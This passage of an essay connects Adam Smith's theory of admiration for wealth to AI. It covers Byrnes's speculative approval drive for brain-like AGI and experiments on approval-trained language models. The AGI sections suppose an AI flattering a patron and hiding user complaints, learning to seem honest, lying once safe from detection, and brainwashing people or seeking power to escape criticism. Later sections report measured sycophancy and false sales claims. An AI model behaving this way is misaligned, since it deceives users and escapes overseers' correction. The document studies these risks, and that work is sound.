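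Modern evidence does not settle the matter either. Shutts and colleagues found that children prefer wealthier children by the age of four or five. A preference that early looks natural, but the children they studied lived in the United States and had already seen large differences in wealth. Durante and colleagues found that people in more unequal societies see the rich as colder. This seems to count against the idea that extreme inequality makes the public feel more warmly towards the rich, although a person can sympathize with a rich man's pleasures without thinking him friendly.

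Sagar and Liu probably better explain what Smith thought the cause was. Smith treats the disposition as part of human nature, and nowhere says that a fairer distribution of wealth would remove it. Rasmussen's reading better explains why the disposition does more harm in some places than in others, which a universal trait cannot explain by itself. The disagreement matters in practice because taxes or inheritance laws might help if extreme inequality is to blame, but if the cause is human nature, people in a more equal country might just admire smaller differences.

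### Whether Smith could have wanted a cure

Smith may not have wanted anyone to remove the cause of the corruption, since he thought that the order of society depended on people's admiration of the rich and great. James Harris, a historian of philosophy, argued in 2020 that Smith cannot have wished to weaken ordinary people's deference. On Harris's reading, Smith expected government to protect the property of the rich against the poor, and thought that governments rest mainly on loyalty that people feel without reasoning about it.

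*The Wealth of Nations* shows why property might need this protection. In a passage that AdamSmithWorks cites on the threat inequality poses to political order, Smith says that for every very rich man there must be at least five hundred poor. His affluence provokes their indignation, and want and envy push them to take what he has. This is surprising, because Smith also said that the mob never envies its superiors. The same labourer might cheer a duke at a procession and resent him during a bad winter, but Smith offers no explanation of this kind, and he needs one to reconcile the two claims. If the poor do envy the rich, property needs the protection of deference even more.

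An individual can keep the deference and drop the mistake, as Hume's man of experience does when he bows to a lord without esteeming him for his rents. Smith's account makes this difficult, at least for the public as a whole, because it holds that most people obey the great out of admiration and not because obedience is useful. If everyone's admiration were corrected, they would need another reason to obey, and Smith thought the calculation of public benefit a poor substitute.

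Harris's argument is therefore strong against any plan to teach the whole public to stop looking up to rank, but weaker as an account of everything Smith wanted. Smith calls the effect of this disposition a corruption and says that it directs contempt "most unjustly" at innocent people. He could think an institution necessary and still regret its effects. He could also hope that some people would judge better than the crowd without fearing for the social order, because he thought they would always be a small party.

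### A remedy in character

Hanley looks for the remedy in Part VI, the account of virtue that Smith added in 1790. As Hanley reads it, Smith starts with the love of praise, which everyone has, and guides it towards the love of praiseworthiness. People can go on caring about esteem, which Smith thought hardly anyone could give up, but they have to become more particular about what they want it for.

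The new part gives Hanley's reading a plausible starting point. In its pages on prudence, Smith calls the desire to deserve and obtain credit and rank among our equals "perhaps, the strongest of all our desires". He adds that this credit depends very much on our character and conduct, and that a virtuous man might wish it to depend on them entirely. Smith's prudent man studies to understand a subject, and not merely to persuade other people that he understands it. Later in Part VI, Smith tells parents not to despair of a vain son under twenty-five, because by forty he may have the talents he now only pretends to have. He says the great secret of education is to direct vanity to proper objects.

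If a boy who boasts of reading Greek goes on to learn it, his vanity has done him some good, and in time he may come to care about the language more than the boast. This is roughly the opposite of what happens to the vain man who pretends to vices he dislikes, and it depends on an audience that can tell whether the boy knows Greek. If his friends are equally impressed by a few memorised lines, he has much less reason to keep studying the grammar.

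Hanley's remedy thus seems to work best where Smith thought people needed it least. A person who tries to deserve esteem has a fair chance of receiving it from equals who know him, and this keeps him trying. At court he may have to keep trying without it. Even in ordinary life the reward is modest, since Smith says that everyday prudence earns only a cold esteem, and not much love or admiration. A young man might understandably hesitate to choose prudence if a new sports car gets him a warmer reception.

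Smith does describe people who no longer need the reward. At the end of his discussion of ambition, he says that only people far above or far below the ordinary standard of human nature despise rank and distinction. Those above it are wise enough to be satisfied with deserving approval, and care little whether anyone notices them. Those below it have become so indifferent that they have forgotten the desire for distinction. Nearly all of us fall between these extremes. A remedy that required everyone to reach the higher standard would fail for most people, though Hanley's version requires only that they move toward it.

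For people who have not reached it, Smith has more practical advice, which is to stay away. He asks whether you have seriously resolved never to exchange your freedom for "the lordly servitude of a court", and says that there is perhaps only one way to keep to it:

> Never enter the place from whence so few have been able to return

Smith thinks it much easier to avoid public admiration than to give it up. Statesmen who have lost office try to despise the honours they can no longer reach, but few succeed. Most spend their days in listless idleness and enjoy themselves only when they talk about their former greatness. Smith quotes La Rochefoucauld, the French writer of maxims, as saying that people commonly move from love to ambition, but hardly ever from ambition to love.

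This advice fits Smith's account of the middling stations better than a purely inward cure does. A person who cannot trust himself to ignore a bad judge can at least try to live among better ones. But not everyone can choose whom they live among. Someone also has to advise the king, and if every honest person followed Smith's advice, only the buffoons would be left to do it.

### People who are misjudged

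These remedies are mostly for people who might pursue the wrong kind of esteem. They do much less for the poor, who suffer from other people's mistakes and may have made none of their own. Political theorists who describe modern democracy as a kind of audience have written about citizens watching their leaders. In *Observed without Sympathy*, Collins (2020) points out that citizens are also watched, and she uses Smith to ask what this is like for those in poverty.

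Collins compares the poor in Smith's book with another of its figures, the innocent man accused of a crime. Smith's most memorable example is Jean Calas, a merchant of Toulouse whom the authorities broke on the wheel and burnt for murdering his son, though he was innocent. Smith says that Calas, an unusually steady man, seemed at the end to protest less at the cruelty of the punishment than at the disgrace it might bring on his memory. Knowing he was innocent did not console him enough. She concludes that mistaken spectators can demoralize even people of sound moral judgment. *Observed without Sympathy* applies the same point to the shame that others direct at a survivor of rape, a case Smith suggests but does not discuss in detail.

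The comparison is not exact, because people accuse the innocent man of something definite, and new evidence might clear him. A poor woman despised for her clothes has no charge to answer, and proving that she is honest may not help, since no one said she wasn't. But Calas lost his life, while each instance of contempt for the poor usually does less harm, though they may face it every week for years.

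Collins's main modern example is welfare. She argues that surveillance makes some American programmes degrading for many participants and helps turn economic inequality into political inequality. She connects this with the decline in political participation, which has been steepest among the lowest earners. If officials have treated a man for years as a probable cheat, he might well doubt that voting or speaking at a public meeting is for people like him. This plausibly explains part of the decline, but people on low incomes have other reasons for not voting, including long shifts and candidates who never visit.

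Her argument also suggests that whether a poor man benefits from being watched depends on who watches him and what they look for. Smith's poor man behaves badly in the great city because nobody watches him. A welfare investigator who counts the toothbrushes in a claimant's bathroom does watch the claimant, but she is not his equal, she is looking for one kind of fault, and he cannot earn her good opinion by being a kind neighbour. The villagers in Smith's example saw the rest of a man's life too, and he could watch them in return.

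Smith did not think good character was enough to protect people from contempt. He says human virtue can overcome pain, poverty, danger and death without its greatest effort, but is much more likely to fail when a person's misery is exposed "to insult and derision". Hanley's remedy might teach a poor man that he deserves respect, and he would probably be glad to know it, but he could still be treated with contempt when he went back to the welfare office.

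## How an approval drive could repeat the drift in a brain-like AGI

Smith thought that nature gave people a desire to please one another, and taught them to feel pleasure when others think well of them and pain when others think badly. He did not try to explain how, but Byrnes has tried, because he wants to know what would happen if programmers gave a similar desire to a brain-like AGI. Byrnes described his model of the human approval drive, which he calls Approval Reward, in 2025, and considered what it might do in a machine in notes published in July 2026. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so he has arguments about how one would behave but no experiments.

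### How Approval Reward works

In this model, the human brain's reward function has dozens of rules, such as that pain is bad and that eating is good when a person is hungry. Another of these rules is Approval Reward, which is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. A man feels good when he tells a friend he has found her lost cat and her face lights up, and bad when he tells her he was the one who left the gate open and she winces. He can feel this way without expecting any favour from her.

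Byrnes proposed a mechanism for this in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He thinks a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces both compassion and the wish to be liked. Compassion is wanting a friend to feel pleasure, and the wish to be liked is wanting her to feel pleasure when she thinks about you. The circuit responds most at moments when she is usually thinking about you, such as when she has just caught your eye.

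The circuit is his hypothesis. He suggests that when the brain registers a thought about another person, it briefly stops attending to its own body and treats whatever feeling comes with the thought as the other person's. He calls his particular examples of social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best. He also says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet found the cells that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. His description of everyday behaviour could still be roughly right even if he is wrong about the neurons.

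Smith's onlooker can misjudge what other people feel, and so can a person in Byrnes's model, where the reward depends on the approval he thinks he is getting. Byrnes illustrates this with a made-up conversation based on an eight-year-old he knows. The boy begs an adult to watch him beat the last opponent in a video game. The adult says he doesn't care, watches, says again that he doesn't care, and walks off, but the boy beams and thanks him.

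People can also reward themselves by imagining approval, though the reward is weaker than when a real person is pleased. Byrnes guesses that some people do this ten thousand times a day, mostly without noticing. When someone he respects compliments one of his posts, he wants to reread it, and he thinks this is because he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph. In his account, pride is largely made up of this kind of imagined approval.

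Byrnes traces three kinds of behaviour to the approval drive. People seek credit and avoid blame. This can make them helpful, but at worst they hide problems and flatter. They also seek prestige, because it is pleasant to be around people who admire them. And they follow the norms of those whose opinion they value, so thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Some writers think prestige is the real aim behind all three. Byrnes disagrees, because someone who brings a friend good news may simply enjoy her pleasure without thinking about his future standing.

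A reader objected that wanting approval does not explain why people punish those who break a norm. The reader argued that punishing a liar can show others that you value honesty, but only if they already take punishment as a sign of what the punisher values. Byrnes replied that ordinary anger could have started the pattern. People get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse, and others learn to infer from the anger what the angry person dislikes. A person can then win approval by getting angry at the right things.

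### Ten users and one patron

In this account, how much a person's opinion matters depends on whether they seem to be a friend or an enemy, and on how strongly the body reacts to the thought of them, which is a rough measure of how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes uses "friends and idols" for people who seem friendly and provoke a strong reaction. A few words from a lifelong hero can change someone's career, for example, while a stranger's compliment is merely pleasant.

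We can write the reward as a sum over people:

reward = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *wₙaₙ*

Here *w* is a person's importance to the learner, and *a* is how warmly that person seems to feel about the learner, from −1 to +1. The formula is shorthand for Byrnes's verbal account and does not come from him. He describes one encounter at a time and does not say that rewards from different people add up.

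Suppose an AGI has to report on software that sometimes deletes people's files. Ten people use the software, and one patron, who is proud of it, pays for its development. The AGI can be candid about the fault or tell the patron that the software is excellent. Its approval drive gives each user's approval a weight of 1 and the patron's a weight of 20.

| Report | Ten users | Patron | Total | Total if the patron's weight were 1 |
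|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | 10 × (+1) = 10 | 20 × (−1) = −20 | −10 | 9 |
| Flattery | 10 × (−0.5) = −5 | 20 × (+1) = 20 | 15 | −4 |

The AGI gets more reward for flattery, although ten of the eleven people prefer candour. With equal weights, it would get more for candour. The two reports earn the same reward when the patron's weight is 7.5, so flattery can earn more even when his weight is less than the ten users' combined weight. With a hundred users and the patron's weight still at 20, candour earns more, with a reward of 80 against −30 for flattery.

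The patron's weight does harm here only because he dislikes hearing about faults. If he valued candour at +1, the honest report would earn 30 and his importance would encourage honesty. In the courts Smith described, the kind of adviser who gained favour also depended on what the prince valued. Vain princes favoured flatterers, whereas Sully had the favour of Henry IV, who valued candour.

Byrnes gives two reasons why powerful people collect flatterers. First, they can choose their company, and they find flatterers pleasant. Second, their subordinates have an approval drive that gives extra weight to important people, so an employee who is fairly frank when he arrives can become a flatterer. Byrnes considers himself unusually frank, but says that the few times he has talked to famous people he admires, he felt a strong pull to impress them. This fits Smith's claim that people defer to the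 great mostly out of admiration, not in hope of a favour.

In the model, a person can also escape disapproval without behaving better. He can stop paying attention to his critics, decide that they are unimportant or hostile, or persuade himself that they are pleased. Byrnes says that people have a motive to do each of these things because disapproval is unpleasant. An AGI with the same drive might learn not to open the users' complaints about their missing files.

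### Would it admire the powerful?

Byrnes does not expect an AGI to have an approval drive unless its programmers write one, and he says nobody yet knows how. He is interested in the drive because he worries that an AGI that lacked it and took pleasure only in other people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He thinks the approval drive works against this in humans by leading them to respect what others want and to take pride in keeping to shared norms.

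What the AGI came to admire would depend partly on how it acquired its pride. Byrnes describes two routes through the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire connoisseurs, so he takes up wine to be someone they would admire. On the "desire-first" route, Bob already loves wine. He is excited to meet people who talk about it well, comes to admire them, and then feels proud when he imagines their approval. Byrnes treats the two routes as ends of a spectrum, and a real connoisseur might have followed both.

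An AGI on the person-first route would tend to admire whatever its idols admired. Among people who respect wealth, it could learn to respect wealth without imagining the pleasures of a palace, much as Smith's vain men copy the manners of the great. On the desire-first route, the AGI's own tastes help select its idols, so one that delighted in difficult proofs might care more about an obscure mathematician's opinion than a billionaire's.

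Powerful people might still get extra weight because more depends on them. An AGI's owners could retrain it or switch it off, so an AGI that measured importance by what was at stake would have reason to watch their moods closely. Smith would not have called this disinterested admiration, at least at first, because it would begin with what the owners could do to the AGI. But once their approval had become rewarding in itself, the AGI might keep seeking it even when nothing was at stake.

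Sympathy could also bias the AGI. Byrnes thinks people constantly decide, without realising it, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and lean towards whichever feels better. Similarly, a man may pick up one piece of litter that spoils his view of a park, but if someone has dumped a whole dumpster's worth there, he sits somewhere else. If an AGI found other people's suffering unpleasant, it might also learn to look elsewhere. Smith said much the same about spectators of poverty. Byrnes lists this among his main worries, because an AGI that stopped seeing some people as objects of sympathy could become as indifferent to them as most of us are to bacteria.

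### Would it learn to seem honest?

Suppose the AGI wants the approval of a supervisor named Hugh, who values honesty. Some of the AGI's actions that Hugh approved of involved honesty and others did not, but all of them led him to express approval. A learner that picked up on this common element would learn how to get Hugh to express approval. Byrnes thinks the person-first route would probably produce a machine that lies and cheats for approval whenever that works.

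He adds that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. A learning system that predicts what will happen next has to keep track of how it comes across, because Hugh reacts to that immediately. The truth of its statements may not affect his reaction for months, if ever. Smith thought that wealth attracts more notice than virtue for a similar reason. Researchers have measured sycophancy in current language models, though these learn differently from the machine Byrnes has in mind.

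Byrnes expects the AGI to learn problematic ways of seeking Hugh's approval before honest ones. He therefore doubts that programmers would have a period when the AGI pleased Hugh only by honest means, during which they could fix its motives.

Byrnes has more hope for the desire-first route. He suggests giving the AGI an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. Neither would make it honest with people, since any capable machine has practical reasons to avoid confusion. But if it came to admire others who explain things clearly, and to take pride in doing the same, it might want to tell people the truth even when they would rather not hear it. He calls the result a "disagreeable nerd" and admits he is describing part of his own temperament.

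Byrnes admits that he does not know exactly how a private pleasure turns into pride in front of others. One possibility is that people assume everyone shares their enthusiasms, as the boy with the video game seems to, but an intelligent machine would soon correct that false belief. He now leans towards explaining the pride by some cross-talk between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about other people, which might last longer. He finds the whole plan convoluted and says he expects it to fail, though he likes the other plans he can think of even less.

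Smith's mathematicians, who were sure of their results and untroubled by public neglect, are a human precedent of sorts. A reader raised a related question in the comments on Byrnes's March 2026 post, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, asking whether the cleverest people go into mathematics because others can check the results. (IDA is a proposed method of training AI that Byrnes thinks would not work.) Byrnes thought praise was part of the reason but not all of it. He has a child who, at about eight, would interrupt a dinner conversation about politics to share something exciting he had just worked out about perfect squares.

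### Would it seek power to win approval?

Smith's courtier can lie to the prince and laugh at his jokes, but he cannot directly change what the prince enjoys. A sufficiently powerful AGI might be able to do that. Byrnes considers a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that wants people to admire it. It might brainwash them into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more intensely than anyone can now. It would have a strong reason to seek power, because enough power would let it ensure that no one criticized it.

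Smith's ambitious man also hoped that power would bring approval, but he could not stop believing that others remembered his crimes. A machine that could edit other people's memories would have much less reason to fear being remembered for its crimes.

Byrnes argues both sides of this danger in his 2026 notes, partly as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says approval keeps people honest because there is usually at least a slight chance that someone will find them out. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could make plans so secure that it would never picture getting caught, so nothing would restrain it.

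The optimist asks Byrnes to look more carefully at his own feelings. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie, even one the other person wouldn't mind. Yet when he is confident he is right, he hardly minds disagreeing with people in public, even if he knows they will be annoyed and think less of him. So his honesty cannot rest mainly on fear of disapproval. He takes pride in being honest and correct, and would not want to fall short of that standard even in private.

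The pessimist answers that pride may need replenishing. People who live without company, or with unchecked power over others, sometimes go badly wrong, perhaps because other people's approval and disapproval no longer reach them. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for about thirty years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee's government detained political opponents without trial, so not everybody would accept the example. The optimist also suggests that engineers might find whatever makes people need contact with others and adjust it in a machine.

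Byrnes concludes that some kinds of pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that this would not happen automatically. He also warns against relying on the machine's caution, because a machine that behaved well only for fear of getting caught would wait until it had a very good plan.

He also discusses a slower danger, in which an AGI might respect social norms but still want something they forbid. Without intending to, it could shift the norms a little at a time until they allowed what it wanted. The optimist thinks a machine with foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove, whereas human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it. That hope is reasonable, but it assumes the AGI's pride would make it object to the early steps, each of which might look harmless.

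### Pride without an audience

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes gives his most detailed reason for thinking that pride could prevent deception. Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. If Alex tricked Hugh into thinking him honest, the real Hugh would approve. But Alex has to consider the plan before carrying it out, and as he does, he imagines Hugh's opinion of it. The imagined Hugh is appalled, so the plan feels bad to Alex now, even if it would work.

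Byrnes takes the idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who developed it in the 2010s. An agent that tries to get a high rating from a human supervisor later on has a reason to deceive or manipulate him. Acting only on plans the supervisor would approve of now removes that reason, because he would reject a plan to brainwash him. An AGI would probably have to evaluate plans billions or trillions of times, too often for people to do it, so it would need a stand-in for the supervisor in its own thinking. Byrnes suggests that the imagined Hugh already does this job in people. He admits that Alex might still go ahead with the trick if other motives were strong enough.

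The judge doesn't have to be alive or even real. People can take pride in acting as Jesus or a cartoon hero would want, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon hero into approving of them. Byrnes's pessimist points out that some people write stories in which their heroes compliment them, but the optimist dismisses the point.

A reader of Byrnes's posts on LessWrong, an online forum, said that the idea reminded him of Smith's impartial spectator. The imagined Hugh resembles that spectator in that he knows everything Alex knows about the plan. But he isn't impartial, because Alex chose him out of admiration, and Byrnes points out that what matters is what Alex believes Hugh values. If Alex instead idolized a swindler for his cunning, his conscience could go wrong too, and he might feel proud of a clever fraud.

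The two accounts also differ about where conscience comes from. In 1790 Smith insisted that the desire to deserve praise rests on a different principle from the desire for praise. Byrnes thinks that pride grows out of a lifetime's experience of approval, which is closer to what Smith had written in the second edition and then removed. If Byrnes is right, an AGI might develop something like the desire to deserve praise without its programmers writing it separately, but the approval it received would affect what it thought praiseworthy.

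One commenter on the March post worried that the imagined judge's standards could come to differ from what is good, with no feedback to correct them. Byrnes did not claim to have a solution, and said the post contained no plan for making AGI safe. But he insisted that some people act on a proud view of themselves even when they are sure nobody will find out, or when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. If even a few people sometimes do this, he argued, a brain can do it, and researchers can try to find out how. Another commenter wondered whether an AI might start to seek approval from its own copies instead of from humans, in which case the copies could drift together with no human opinion to correct them.

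### Choosing the weights

Smith's princes inherited their importance, but an AGI's programmers could decide how much each person's approval should count. In the patron example, equal weights are enough to make candour the more rewarding choice. Byrnes suggests a related change, having the AGI treat everyone as a friend. He thinks the same circuit makes people enjoy their enemies' suffering, and he would prefer to leave that spite out of a machine if the rest still works without it.

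Weighting everyone's approval equally would stop one person from dominating, but it would not make anyone a better judge. If most users preferred to hear that their files were safe, the AGI would tell them so. Byrnes similarly complains that the person-first route lets designers choose whose approval the AGI cares about but gives them little control over how it gets that approval.

The weights might also change after the programmers set them. How important one person seems to another depends on experience, and Byrnes notes that the desires people form can in turn change whom they admire. If programmers wanted an AGI to learn about people as we do, they might have to let it learn who matters, and it could then learn to favour the powerful from the way everyone else treats them. Programmers also have employers, and a patron who pays for the whole project might consider 20 a reasonable weight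 for himself.

Byrnes would not remove the desire for real people's approval altogether. He thinks this desire has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness, as well as bad ones, such as flattery, so he hopes to balance it against other motives. He has no figure for the right balance.

### Did evolution aim people at status?

To make an AGI honest, its designers would have to aim it at something it could recognise only after a good deal of learning. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, a LessWrong post, argues that evolution managed this with status. People recognise and pursue status whether the local mark of it is money, technical skill or success in war, and some plan for decades to get it. The post contrasts this with the usual story that evolution failed, in which natural selection favours whatever spreads an animal's genes but did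 not make people want to spread theirs, as their use of condoms shows.

Critics replied that evolution was not trying to make people want status, so it cannot be said to have succeeded. A company that set out to build an honest AGI but got one that reliably pursued popularity would have failed. A footnote in the post raises a similar worry, that the target may have been chosen to fit the outcome.

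Byrnes doubts that people are born with a desire for status as such. At lunch a boy might want to sit at the popular table, and at dinner he might dream of becoming a film star, without any idea that connects the two. Both futures attract him because he imagines people liking him. Byrnes thinks genes can make this feeling rewarding but could not do the same for genetic success, which nobody can measure within their own lifetime.

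*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* was later restated by its author, who called the original badly written and defended a narrower claim, that evolution can give an animal a long-term goal beyond a list of sights and sounds. For example, people work for prestige on internet forums where they never see a face. By contrast, a man may still find a woman attractive after learning she is infertile, which suggests that evolution gave him a taste for certain features rather than a desire for children. The restatement adds that none of this shows it is easy to give an AI the right goals. Byrnes answered that the reward for approval probably starts with face-to-face meetings and then spreads to situations that seem similar, including online ones.

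The two views differ on whether people would become attached to flattering chatbots. Someone who wanted status would notice that a chatbot's praise didn't raise his standing among other people. If he only wanted to feel liked, he might stay at home with the chatbot.

On either view, people can attach the drive to almost any mark of status, which fits Smith's examples from Rome and the court of France. This also suggests that a rule against pursuing one mark would do little to stop an AGI from drifting. If its designers kept it from caring about money, it might pursue user ratings or citations instead.

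### What the drift needs

Smith attributed admiration for the rich to sympathy. An AGI without sympathy could still follow much of the path he described, because it would seek approval from humans. People who already respect wealth and rank would reward it for doing the same.

An AGI might confuse the two kinds of respect more than people do. Smith thought people could tell respect for virtue from respect for wealth if they paid attention to what they felt. But if the AGI's reward arrives as a single number, it can't tell from that number whether Hugh was pleased by good advice or by a good impression, so its designers would have to give it some other way to distinguish them. On the person-first route, the AGI needs only its idols' approval, so it could also imitate them, faults included, without sharing their pleasures.

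Envy and disinterested admiration, as Smith described them, depend on human feelings, and so does much of what he thought would make the ambitious man regret his success. His usurper is miserable because he wanted an honour he knows he does not deserve. A machine that wanted only praise would not care whether it deserved it, and if it could also control what people believed, it would not have to worry about being found out. Byrnes hopes that a closer copy of the human drive would bring some of our pride, and so some capacity for shame. It might also bring our habit of paying more attention to important people.

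## What AI systems trained on human approval do

Developers already train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on human approval, so researchers can test some of Smith's claims by experiment.

### Training on human preference

A developer begins by training a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but often makes a poor assistant. The developer next trains it to imitate good answers written by people or by other models, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. Then people look at pairs of answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, usually so that

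probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

The reward model predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and predicts that about 88 per cent of people will choose A when A leads by 2 points. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Most combine people's preferences with other signals, such as whether an answer is correct.

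The reward model learns which answer people chose but not why. If raters who cannot check the facts pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 60 per cent of the time, the reward model will learn to score the wrong answer about 0.4 points higher. The language model will then learn to sound confident.

Training on approval can change how a model behaves without making it want approval, just as a farmer can breed sweeter melons by saving seed only from the sweetest, without giving the melons any desire to please him. A model that flatters its users may therefore have no desire for approval, so these experiments cannot show whether a machine would come to love praise as Smith's vain man does. They can test two claims that don't depend on what the machine wants: that whoever is shaped by approval learns what the judges reward instead of what deserves reward, and that judges give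 too much credit to signs of status.

### Winning customers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience and then checked whether they had become less truthful. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of twenty people with different biographies, who read two messages at a time and chose between them. One training method taught the models to imitate the message most of the audience preferred, and the other also taught them to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

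These results are for the version with the audience's thoughts. A model only as good as the original would beat it 50 per cent of the time.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | Messages with false or misleading claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
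| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons.

In most rows, success and falsehood rose together, as Smith would have expected. The audience read only the messages and could not know what the watch case was made of, so a false detail could please them as much as a true one. But most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and Llama's social media posts won more followers while becoming more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales, so the audience may not have been rewarding the false claims. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent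 gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales claims again increased, by 18 per cent on average, and so did populist rhetoric in the campaign statements. Election disinformation did not change on average.

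Something other than the audience's ignorance could be the cause. Training on lively pitches may make a model more specific, and specific claims are wrong more often whatever the audience thinks of them. The simulated audience may also have favoured writing that resembled its own, as El and Zou acknowledge. Training three copies of the same model could help separate these explanations. One would learn from pitches chosen by an audience that sees only the pitches, another from pitches chosen by an audience that also has the product description, and the third from pitches picked at random. If Smith's explanation is right, the copy whose audience saw only the pitches should become the least truthful.

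### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. The new version flattered people, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This resembles a change of weights in the patron example.

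Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong. Approval misled the company in both training and testing. The two mistakes are linked, because flattery that earns a thumbs-up during training will probably earn one in a trial too.

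OpenAI published no measurements with this account, and it had made several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the buttons mattered. OpenAI could find out by training the same model with and without them. It could also ask people to rate the advice again a month later, after they had followed it. If users had rewarded answers that merely pleased them, the later ratings should be lower.

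### Giving way when a user objects

In an early study of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that chat models often drop a correct answer when the user doubts it. They traced this to training on preferences that favored agreement. Many researchers have since blamed sycophancy on training with human preferences, which would fit Byrnes's prediction that a machine seeking approval will deceive people to get it.

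Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* by measuring the same models before and after each stage of training. They compared 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. They also measured the effect of a user's suggestion separately from how firmly the model already held its answer, because a count of changed answers depends on both.

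For example, suppose a model favours the right answer over a particular wrong one by 8 to 1, and a user's suggestion of the wrong one divides those odds by four. The model still favours the right answer by 2 to 1, so it keeps its answer. A less certain model that began at 4 to 3 would end at 1 to 3 and switch, although the suggestion divided both models' odds by the same amount. Yao and colleagues found that later training makes models much more certain of their answers, so they may change fewer answers without giving the user's claim any less weight.

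The results were different once a model had already answered and the user wrote back, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models that the researchers could measure mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of their correct answers on the questions they had been least certain about, and between 6 and 52 per cent, depending on the model, on those they had been most certain about. When the user instead named a wrong answer, models with later training followed it on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had got right. Most of them gave up answers they had been confident in nearly as readily as answers they had doubted, so it is hard to explain the change as a sensible response to uncertainty.

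Training seems to teach models to give way, but Yao and colleagues found the habit already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. In the Tülu-3 family, the habit was strongest at that stage and preference training reduced it, while in the OLMo-2 family it grew at every stage. Preference training therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The models may have been imitating example conversations in which the user was usually right to object, or treating the user's opinion as an instruction.

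To test Smith's claim, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same examples, in which the assistant keeps its correct answers. They would then train one copy on ratings from people who know the answers and the other on ratings from people who don't. If approval from raters who don't know the answers causes the problem, only the second copy should learn to abandon correct answers. Yao and colleagues mainly tested models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards, and looked only at the answer letter each model chose. A model that reasons before it answers may behave differently.

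### Papers from famous universities

Smith also claimed that people give the rich and the great more credit than they deserve. Developers and editors now use language models to judge work, so researchers can test whether the name on the work affects a model's judgment. Several have done this by giving a model the same academic paper under different names.

In *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini acted as editor and reviewer for ten papers that a leading journal had already published. The researchers attached invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less prestigious public universities nearby, and collected 402,500 responses. When the author came from a less prestigious university, the model rated the paper's quality about 1.0 per cent lower as editor and 0.6 per cent lower as reviewer. As reviewer, it recommended rejecting 7.2 per cent of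 these papers, against an average of 6.7 per cent, though this result was fragile. As editor, it showed no reliable difference in how many papers it rejected outright.

Female authors did worse relative to male authors at less prestigious universities than at famous ones, and the gap in rejection recommendations was 1.6 percentage points.

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half of which the conference had accepted. Most comparisons ended in a tie. On the accepted papers, GPT-4o-mini gave the same rating in 78.5 per cent of comparisons, favoured the author from the stronger university in 15.3 per cent and favoured the author from the weaker university in 6.2 per cent. The researchers also calculated ratings to two decimal places from the probabilities a model gave to each possible score.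 On this measure, Ministral 8B favoured the stronger university in 68.6 per cent of comparisons on accepted papers, although its whole-number ratings had tied in 94.2 per cent. Because a difference of 0.01 counted as a win, this shows that the lean was common but not that it was large.

The models also preferred senior researchers to undergraduates, and authors with a hundred leading publications to those with none. One review included the remark "The authors are from CMU [Carnegie Mellon University], so that's a good sign."

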